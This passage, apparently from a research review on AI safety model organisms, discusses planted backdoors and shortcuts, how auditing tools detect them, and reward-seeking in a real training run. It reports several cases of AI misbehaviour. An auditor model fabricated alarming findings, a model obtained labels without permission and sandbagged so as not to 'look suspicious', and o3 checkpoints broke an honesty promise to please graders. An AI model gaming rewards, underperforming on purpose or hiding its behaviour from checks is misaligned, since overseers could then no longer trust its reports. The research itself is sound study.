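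These features were much less useful against a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly. The researchers chose and planted the behaviour in every one of these backdoors, so the results don't show whether a model uses the same features for a behaviour it has inferred, which is more like a misgeneralized goal.

### When training selects among existing policies

Further training might also improve a model's behaviour on the training tasks without changing its underlying tendencies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this happens. They presented an earlier version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, at a 2026 ICLR workshop.

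Their starting point is a model that behaves like a mixture of several policies. For a prompt x, it gives answer y with probability

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

where w_i is the weight of policy i. Suppose that training can change the weights but not the policies themselves. Each weight is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and training adjusts the numbers η_i to increase the average reward. If policy i earns r_i on the training tasks and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, then

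$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Over time, only policies with the highest reward keep any weight, regardless of how they behave on other tasks. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight extends its lead for as long as worse policies remain. Confounded training creates such a tie between the intended goal and a proxy goal, so in this simplified picture, training favors whichever goal starts with more weight.

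To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. The model answered as Alice or Bob about equally often.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model can't have lost the ability to answer them. The researchers saw the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

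Another version used years in place of letters. One policy answered questions labelled up to 2024 and refused later ones, and two others had cut-offs of 2025 and 2026. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions did the same for the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept training on the latest tasks would always have a model that refused the next year's. But every planted policy refused 2027 questions, so training had no policy to select that answered them. It did not create one either, at least in these short runs.

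These models differ from those in *Sleeper Agents* because training on one kind of input worsens their behaviour on the other. The developer's choice of training data also determines where the model fails. This resembles goal misgeneralization, in which training determines which of several possible goals a model ends up with. However, each policy was still taught directly, and each policy's answers included its name. Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction deliberately artificial, and it is unclear how often ordinary models already contain policies of this kind.

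### Which differences matter most?

An arbitrary trigger tends to work like a switch. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a reference to one section of a particular internet standard. The researchers expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, but when they tested 42 phrases, they found that the backdoor was narrower.

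Meaningful cues have wider and more gradual effects. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Nobody had planted the maritime or fishing-trip phrase as a trigger.

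Proxy goals usually depend on meaningful features, so their effects may appear gradually. An agent that has learned to run to the right will still collect a coin just short of the wall, but it will miss more coins as they are placed further from its path. Tests under slightly changed conditions could therefore give some warning of a misgeneralized goal, whereas tests on inputs that resemble a secret trigger might reveal nothing. In this respect, experiments with arbitrary triggers probably make misgeneralized goals look harder to notice than they are.

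Gradual effects can still be easy to miss when they are weak. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code it was trained on, 0.41% were misaligned. At that rate, a test with 100 answers would include no misaligned ones about two times out of three.

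For removing a behaviour, the way the model acquired it matters more than how suddenly it appears. If a model inferred a behaviour from ambiguous data, training it again on similar data may produce the same inference. ARC's theoretical work provides an example. In its formal game, an attacker chooses a normal function and a backdoored one that disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs. The trigger is chosen at random, after the normal function but before the backdoored one. A defender with unlimited computing power can reliably detect when the trigger is present if and only if

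$$\varepsilon \ll \frac{1}{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)}$$

where VC(𝓕), the *VC dimension*, reflects how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class 𝓕 that the attacker chose from. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect on some input, the defender flags that input as the trigger. This works because the random inputs are unlikely to include the trigger, so the new models learn the normal behaviour without the backdoor.

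ARC doubts that this defence would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would not be random and the new models could develop the same problem. The second objection applies equally to goal misgeneralization. New agents trained to copy the CoinRun agent on ordinary levels would probably also learn to run right. When the coin moved, they would all ignore it, and the defender would see no disagreement.

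## Does the way a shortcut is planted change what researchers find?

Researchers can train the same habit into a model in several ways, such as with example conversations, invented documents or DPO. If an auditing method then detects the habit, the method may be good at finding habits of that kind, or it may only be detecting side effects of the fine-tuning. In three relevant studies, published between October 2025 and October 2026, most of the model organisms had false beliefs or odd fixations rather than shortcuts, but researchers plant shortcuts with the same training methods.

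### Traces in a model's activations

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's activations. To see what fine-tuning changed, researchers run the same text through the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it, and subtract one list from the other:

$$\delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

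This *activation difference* is a list of numbers, which researchers can translate into words with the *logit lens*. A model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a probability for each possible next token. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to an activation difference, or to the activations of an earlier layer, and look at the most probable tokens. If these include "oven" and "recipe" when the text is about football, the fine-tuning probably concerned baking.

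In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, played a guessing game with a secret word or, in one case, showed a preference for cats. The researchers averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They translated the averages into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related tool that inserts the difference into a prompt and records what the model would write next. With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of organism.

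They also added the difference to a model's activations while it was writing. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee", even though it had been fine-tuned only on number sequences.

An agent built on GPT-5 received these results, could send five prompts to each model, and identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the results, an agent that could send 50 prompts did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the traces seem to come from training on one narrow topic.

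Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they swapped one part of the fine-tuned model's activations for the matching part from the original model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{after}}$$

P picks out the part of an activation that lies along the average difference, so the swap removes the constant shift and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift came from overfitting. The third had changed so much overall that its result on ordinary text was unclear.

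The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. One unrelated text for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less thoroughly when unrelated data was mixed in, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

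### One habit, seven training methods

An organism that shows its habit more often may also be easier to audit, so a fair comparison of training methods has to keep the habit equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with 61 organisms built on two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They planted three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training until the organisms with a given habit showed it about equally often. For example, the OLMo organisms with the submarine habit showed it on 75–81% of military prompts. On unrelated prompts, the organisms in the main comparison almost never showed their habits.

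Six of the seven methods add the habit to a finished model, using example conversations, invented documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh plants the habit during the model's ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the researchers repeated the original DPO stage of about 378,000 preference pairs and changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs.

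They then tried to identify each habit with several tools, including an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator who relied on the oracle's descriptions named the right habit.

| How the organism acquired its habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| All seven methods, on average | 41.1% |
| During ordinary post-training | 10.8% |
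| Distillation from a trained organism, on average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from an organism made with DPO after post-training | 6.0% |

In *distillation*, a clean "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, always pairing a student from one model family with a teacher from the other. They suggest that a student avoids the unnatural style of the original training data because it sees only the teacher's ordinary answers. Distillation doesn't always hide a habit from the oracle, which did well on students whose teachers were only instructed to show the habit. But this result is hard to interpret because those teachers also showed the habit on unrelated topics.

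Planting the habit during post-training usually made it hard to detect by steering too, but this method differs from the others in ways besides its realism. The OLMo organism with the submarine habit was trained at a low learning rate on about 7,000 preference pairs that carried the habit, mixed with 378,000 others. One of its counterparts learned the habit from 368 pairs at four times that rate. The study cannot establish whether the ordinary data, the lower learning rate or the earlier starting point made the habit harder to detect.

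Mixing in unrelated data did not by itself reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons on OLMo with equal amounts of planted and unrelated data, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the advice of Minder and colleagues. But they kept the number of planted documents fixed, so their mixed organisms also held the false beliefs less firmly, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the habit equally frequent. Some of the benefit that Minder and colleagues found from mixing may therefore have come from a weaker planted belief.

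When the researchers trained organisms on new submarine data generated by a language model, the organisms were harder to read with the logit lens and steering, although they showed the habit about as often. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method produced the most readable organism. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only for the cake habit, which was already hard to detect.

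Two model organisms can therefore behave almost identically and still give opposite impressions of an auditing tool. Szablewski and colleagues had made the rates of the planted behaviour nearly equal, so measuring those rates doesn't reveal the difference. The training method can also affect what a model learns. For example, DPO spread the exploitation of reward-model biases further than supervised fine-tuning did.

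### Checking for collateral damage

Wang and colleagues, who planted the rheumatoid arthritis bias mentioned earlier, argue that researchers should also check how much of the original model's behavior remains after the planting. Besides the rates with and without the trigger, they measure general knowledge on MMLU, chat quality on MT-Bench, and two kinds of naturalness. They divide the knowledge and chat scores by those of the original model and cap each ratio at 1.

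To test whether the reasoning is natural, a language model receives solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses whether the organism or the original model wrote them. If it is right in a share d of cases, the score is

$$s_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\bigl(2(1-d),\,1\bigr)$$

The score is 1 when the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 when the judge is always right. The other naturalness score uses tokens extracted from activation differences on unrelated text. It is 1 minus the share of those tokens that are relevant to the planted behaviour.

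Wang and colleagues applied these checks to Pando, a public set of small models that follow hidden rules when they advise on buying a car. A simple rule might be to recommend any car from 2010 or earlier. Pando's developers had planted the rules with supervised fine-tuning. Wang's team planted the same rules again with DPO for 80 of the models, requiring at least 95% accuracy on each rule. Chat quality rose from about 86% of the original model's to 94%, and the reasoning score rose from 0.47 to about 0.88.

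They then gave a language model ten of an organism's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, and asked it to infer the rule. Across the 80 pairs, changes in the validation scores accounted for a quarter of the variation in how much retraining helped the logit lens, beyond what the rules' complexity explained. There was no reliable link for most of the other eight tools.

In one organism, the advice depended largely on the car's make. When the original version advised against a BMW, "BMW" appeared among the top ten tokens 13 times across the layers and examples, compared with 64 times in the retrained version. Before retraining, the agent mostly inferred a rule about price alone, which predicted 56% of new decisions. After retraining, its rules usually included the make and predicted 74–77%.

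Comparing models with different rules can be misleading, because simple rules were easier to guess and planting them also did less damage to a model's general ability. Among the original Pando models, those that had kept more of their general ability were easier to audit with almost every tool. The same was true for an agent that saw only the ten decisions and had no other contact with the model, so the model's general ability couldn't have helped it. The relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how simple the rules were. Comparing two organisms with the same rule avoids the problem.

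### Merging an organism with the original model

To reduce the damage further, Wang and colleagues average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.60 after planting (invented numbers). With q = 0.8, the merged weight is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. The merged model keeps 80% of the change planting made to each weight.

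Lowering q to 0.8 doesn't necessarily remove 20% of the planted behaviour. In an organism biased by patients' age, the rate of biased answers hardly changed down to q = 0.8, and it became too low to count as a successful planting only at 0.6 or below. As q fell, the organism's accuracy on general medical questions recovered from 82% of the original model's towards 97%. The bias probably persists because a multiple-choice answer depends on which option scores highest, so the planted option can lose some of its lead and still be chosen.

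Merged organisms had the best average validation scores for all three planted biases, but they beat DPO alone by only about 0.01 at most. Choosing DPO over supervised fine-tuning made a bigger difference, mainly because DPO preserved more medical knowledge.

Mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training on one chat collection, for example, the organisms used bullet lists in 11.1% of their mathematics solutions, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The extra data also had little to fix, because the activation differences of the unmixed organisms had hardly any readable traces. On this evidence, unrelated data can remove such traces but can also make reasoning less natural, so it makes little sense to add it without checking for both problems.

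### Three clinical shortcuts

The researchers planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, each a shortcut in medical reasoning. One was the link between women and rheumatoid arthritis. The other two were meant to make the model choose aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28 and a low dose for Asian patients. The patient's trait was the trigger, as in a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues made the biased answer medically correct in half of the training cases that contained the trigger. If it had always been correct, the model could have learned to answer correctly without using the patient's sex, age or race. If it had always been wrong, the training would have damaged the model's medical knowledge more. They trained the model to give only the letter of its answer, so that any reasoning it wrote in the tests would come from habits the model had before this training.

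An auditing agent saw ten of an organism's answers and could then question the organism and describe any bias it found. A judge graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent scored highest on race and lowest on age. The traits rank in the same order in the table, which shows how often the model's reasoning openly used the patient's trait when it chose the biased answer.

| Planted shortcut | Organisms audited | Reasoning used the trait |
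|---|---|---|
| Asian patient, low dose | 61 | 79% |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% |

Across organisms, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the success of an agent that used only conversation. Exam questions rarely mention race, so the researchers had to add it to the cases, which may have made it more conspicuous than age. The comparison therefore doesn't show that racial shortcuts are generally easier to find.

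Interpretability tools helped with the race bias but not always with the others. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the average grade for the age bias by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium without ever testing the patient's age. The agent also gave up early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns with conversation alone, so the grades may understate what a more persistent auditor could find.

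### Does realistic training hide a planted behaviour?

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made a habit harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on organisms that had stayed close to the original model, even among 19 of the same OLMo organisms. Among organisms with the same habit, the logit lens revealed more of it in those with higher MMLU scores (rank correlation 0.76).

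The most important difference is what the researchers applied the lens to. Szablewski and colleagues mainly used activation differences, while the correlation of 0.76 comes from the organism's own activations, with nothing subtracted. When Wang and colleagues used differences on the same organisms, the correlation was only 0.16. The original data for the submarine habit show the same contrast. The table gives the average probability, in parts per 100,000, the lens assigned to submarine-related tokens in a middle layer.

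| Training method | Activation difference | Organism alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO during post-training | 5 | 81 |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 24 | 51 |
| DPO afterwards | 29 | 54 |
| Conversations, mixed data | 48 | 24 |
| Conversations | 43 | 24 |

The organism from post-training has the faintest trace in the left column and the strongest in the right. But the right column is weak evidence, because none of its values rises above the noise level that Szablewski and colleagues estimated by searching for the same words in organisms with other habits. In the last layer, the organism from post-training came lowest on both measures. Wang and colleagues list the tokens behind their result, and the most frequent is the fragment "/sub", which is common in file paths and web addresses unrelated to submarines.

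Even so, the two columns could differ for a good reason. An activation difference shows what training changed. Narrow training may have shifted every activation towards its topic, and that shift is easy to see in the difference. The organism's own activations contain everything the model represents at that moment, so a small shift is hard to see in them, while a concept the model is using may stand out.

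The text used to test the model matters for the same reason. The Pando models were applying their car-buying rules when the researchers read their activations, and the clinical organisms were answering medical questions. But the activation oracle and the steering tests of Szablewski and colleagues used prompts unrelated to the habit. A shortcut planted with little damage might leave almost no trace when the model processes unrelated text, yet still be readable when the model uses it.

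The correlation may also reflect something about DPO other than closeness to the original model. Among the 19 OLMo organisms, those trained with DPO usually had both higher MMLU scores and clearer logit-lens readings than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small.

Their clinical organisms don't support a general rule either. They examined these with the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. For the race bias, the lens revealed more relevant tokens in organisms with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but for the gender bias, it revealed fewer in organisms with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). The evidence that narrow training leaves artificial traces in activation differences is much stronger than the evidence that well-preserved organisms are easier to interpret.

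This matters when auditing ordinary models, which may have no suitable earlier version to subtract. The tools Szablewski and colleagues used mostly worked better with one. They usually subtracted the model from before the DPO stage. When they instead subtracted a model that had gone through the same stage without the habit, the logit-lens results often changed considerably.

### Damaged organisms and leaked training data

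Some published model organisms also behave strangely in ordinary conversation. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported two to three weeks of exploratory tests on three public collections: models with strong characters, such as a poetic one; emergently misaligned models; and AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors.

Almost all the organisms had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Many followed instructions less well and were worse at predicting web text, even when their MMLU scores held up. An AuditBench model that defers to users also produced properly formatted reasoning in 56% of its responses, down from 100%.

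The clearest evidence of a flaw concerns the training data. Some of the AuditBench models had learned their behaviours from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When the team asked a model trained to flatter users what had inspired the author of "this book", it named PRISM-4. References to PRISM-4 or its fictional makers appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 responses from models based on Qwen. The team examined 300 of these responses and judged the references in 41% of them to be completely unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

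By these figures, roughly 3% of all responses gave away the behaviour for no apparent reason. An auditor who read 100 responses would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. Success on these models would therefore be weak evidence that the auditor could find a goal that no training document had described.

In a reply under the post, one of AuditBench's developers explained that they had trained the models without reasoning and had given the Qwen models a new conversation format with no place for reasoning. This probably explains the broken reasoning. The developer added that their main results came from Llama models. Another commenter had also seen reasoning models get much worse after fine-tuning without reasoning, so other model organisms may have the same problem.

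Another respondent considered most of the evidence weak, apart from the loss of coherent preferences. They argued that predicting web text is a poor test for a chat model, that the MMLU losses were small, and that a model trained to be poetic or funny would naturally follow precise instructions less well. On this view, the models still work as intended, but their planted behaviours are too conspicuous to test auditors rigorously.

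The objection is persuasive about the benchmark scores, but it doesn't explain the leaks, which are an example of the conspicuousness that its author concedes. Other researchers replied that they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms, including some with backdoors. They had a model write many continuations, then ranked these by how much more probability the model assigned them than a reference model did. The planted behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or 100.

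Experiments that plant a cue through reinforcement learning have no invented documents to leak, but damage to the model can still distort their results. A cue is more useful to a model that has become worse at mathematics. A control trained on shuffled cues should share much of the damage, so it is a safer comparison than the original model. Subtracting the control's activations instead of the original model's might also remove traces of the topic that both trained models share, so that more of what remains reflects the shortcut.

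### What a planted-shortcut study should report

These results suggest some checks that would help readers separate the effects of a shortcut from those of the planting:

- how often the model shows the behaviour with and without the cue, compared with both the original model and a control that had the same training without the planted correlation
- how well the model does the intended task without the cue, and whether its general knowledge, conversation and reasoning have changed
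- the number of planted examples, their share of the data, the learning rate and any unrelated data
- results for the same shortcut planted by at least one other method, adjusted so that the behaviour is equally frequent, with several training runs of each
- for interpretability tools, the texts, layers and reference model used, and the score on models without the shortcut
- what an auditor can discover through conversation alone, including any leaked training data

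## How closely do planted shortcuts resemble those that arise on their own?

A study could pass all of these checks and still describe a shortcut unlike any that arises in ordinary training. How much that matters depends on why the researchers built the model organism.

*Worst-case* organisms, such as the models in *Sleeper Agents*, make a problem as hard as possible to test a safety method. If safety training can remove a fault designed to be hard to remove, it should also remove milder ones. This inference holds only if the planted fault is the harder one to remove, and a backdoor is not always harder to remove than a misgeneralized goal.

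A *natural* organism comes from a training process that a developer might plausibly use, perhaps with one change. Models that became emergently misaligned after narrow fine-tuning are examples. If the fault appears, realistic training can produce it. Its absence is only weak evidence that realistic training can't, since a slightly different process might still produce it.

A *constructed* model organism has an unwanted property because researchers trained the model to have it, as with the model that exploits 52 invented biases of reward models. Researchers can use it to learn how a model with that property behaves, but not how a model would come to have it. The evidence is better if organisms built in unrelated ways behave alike, but they can behave differently. When auditing tools were tested on the models with cake and submarine habits, the results depended on how the researchers had planted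 the habit.

Most planted-cue experiments combine constructed and natural elements. In the option-A experiment, for instance, the researchers constructed the training data, but nobody taught the models what to do when A was wrong, so their behaviour in those cases was natural.

### What a laboratory organism represents

Biologists have the same difficulty with mice and fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes Ankeny and Leonelli's distinction between an organism's *representational scope* (how many other species it can stand for) and its *representational target* (which of their features it stands for). The scope can differ from one target to the next. The CoinRun agent probably represents a very wide class of systems in showing that correct rewards can leave the goal undetermined. But the finding that counterexamples in 2% of levels greatly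 reduced the failure may not hold outside CoinRun.

The entry also distinguishes *exemplars*, which represent a whole class, from *surrogates*, which stand in for a particular target in an experiment. A surrogate must respond to an intervention as its target would, but can have a different origin. Psychiatric researchers, for instance, study single traits in animals, such as poor working memory, without reproducing the history of a disorder like schizophrenia. A researcher who tests a remedy on a planted shortcut is using the shortcut as a surrogate, so its artificial origin is not in itself an objection. But the researcher must show that the remedy would affect an unplanted shortcut in the same way.

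Some philosophers justify extrapolating from mice to people on the grounds that the two share ancestry. Planted and unplanted shortcuts have a similar connection, because they arise in the same pretrained models under the same training algorithms. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that shared ancestry is a less secure basis for extrapolation when the organism studied and the one it stands in for have lived in different environments. Experimenters who plant a shortcut change the training data, which is the nearest thing a model has to an environment.

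### Unplanted shortcuts in images and text

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older example of an unplanted shortcut, a pneumonia classifier from 2018 that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of the disease. If pneumonia is more common among one hospital's patients, the hospital predicts the diagnosis even though every label is correct, so the training is confounded without anyone having designed it that way.

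Among studies of language models, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) most directly connects planted shortcuts with those that arise on their own. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate a subject area with the grammar of the prompts about it. A model they tested answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

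To test whether a correlation in the training data could cause this, they planted one. They took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so it would not reveal the subject. Then they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The instruction-tuned versions completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the original pattern, but only 40–51% when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another subject. The largest model did no better than the smallest.

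The researchers also tested ordinary models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. Only OLMo-2-7B had definitely trained on these tasks. The table compares it with the 7-billion-parameter model that had the planted correlation. In each cell, the first number is accuracy with the task's own sentence patterns, and the second is accuracy with patterns from elsewhere.

| Change to the wording | Planted: facts | Unplanted: judging sentiment | Unplanted: judging whether one sentence follows from another |
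|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| Words of opposite meaning | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.43 |

After the planting, the model did just as well with words of opposite meaning as with synonyms, provided the pattern was right. In the ordinary model, opposite words nearly halved accuracy on sentiment. The unplanted shortcut therefore looks weaker, and the ordinary model evidently paid more attention to what the instruction meant. (The tasks differ too, so the planting can't account for the whole contrast.)

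The evidence for the unplanted shortcut also has a weakness. Shaib and colleagues didn't know exactly how patterns were distributed in the ordinary models' training data, so they counted a pattern as belonging to a task if the model answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it answered wrongly. A model whose answers vary with the wording for any reason would then do worse on synonyms of the "foreign" prompts, because these are near copies of prompts it had already failed. Part of the drop in the two right-hand columns therefore comes from the method. The planted experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

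The same paper reports that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each request. The exercises contained no refusals, so the model may have learned to answer prompts of this form. Grammar can't fully explain the drop, because an instruction with the same parts of speech but different words lowered refusals only to about 36%, and an exact instruction from the mathematics data raised them to 48%. The model seems to have associated answering with particular phrases more than with sentence patterns.

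### Flawed rewards that nobody planted

Models can also exploit reward flaws that nobody planted. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models, most of which had hidden behaviours planted through standing instructions. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, then tried a simple yes-or-no reward on models with planted behaviours. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better.

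Much larger models do this too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers' own documents report reward hacking in recent frontier models, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated. They also cite research suggesting that it could spread to deception and the sabotage of research. In one case, which Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, a model obtained the correct labels for a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

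The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may be far less likely to cheat during complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026). Less cheating is good for users, but it doesn't show what the models have learned, because a model that does whatever it expects graders to reward would also stop cheating once it expected them to penalize cheating.

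### Reward-seeking in a real training run

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure that tendency in a model where nobody had planted it. They applied their contrastive documents, which give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders reward, to *checkpoints* (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

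In one test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. According to one set of documents, graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. According to the other set, the reverse is true. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: graders reward completing the task | Documents: graders reward honesty | Difference |
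|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it was given any documents. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, probably because so much of their content is about honesty. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

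To check whether later checkpoints were simply more responsive to documents of any kind, the researchers also compared pairs of authorities that did not include a grader, such as users and developers. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was much stronger in some evaluations than in others.

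The model's written reasoning would not have fully explained its actions. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

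Outsiders can't tell whether this behavior is goal misgeneralization or, in part, learned reward hacking, because they can't check whether every reward in the training run was correct.

Reward-seeking is also an exception to the rule that counterexamples weaken a shortcut. If an agent has learned to run to the end of the level, researchers can correct it by moving the coin. But Højmark and colleagues argue that a model which correctly predicts what its grader wants will score just as well on the counterexamples as one with the intended goal. In the terms used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no situation with a correct reward is distinguishing, so even an ideal search for high-regret levels would find nothing to penalize. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes a model that predicts its grader's judgments very well. A less competent reward-seeker would make mistakes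 that training could penalize.

### Measuring what training selects for

Researchers can't set the correlation for an unplanted trait, but they can try to measure how training changes the trait. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) borrow a method for this from evolutionary biology. They compare the problem to a breeding experiment begun in 1959, in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

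Let s be a score for how much of the trait an answer shows, and let T be the model's average score. A training update makes some answers more likely and others less likely. If ω is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, then the average changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. The first term, *selection*, is positive if the update favours answers that show the trait. The second term, *transmission*, covers cases where the same answer gets a different score after the update. It is zero for any trait that is visible in the answer itself, such as agreeing with a user's hint, because the answer shows that trait whichever version of the model wrote it.

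Suppose 30% of a model's answers follow a hint, and an update makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely (the numbers are invented). The covariance between following the hint and this multiplier is 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.06, so hint-following rises to 36%. This can happen even if the reward isn't defined in terms of hints, as long as answers that follow them earn more than average.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the calculation on a planted cue. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of training questions, depending on the run. After training, they changed which wrong option the suggestion named and checked whether the model's answers changed with it. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every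 wrong suggestion. At 10% and 25%, the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. The summed selection terms matched the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the answer always changes with the suggestion.

They then applied the same calculation to traits that nobody had planted. They tracked 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base's internal activity while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start mostly became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers mostly became weaker. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates. The calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

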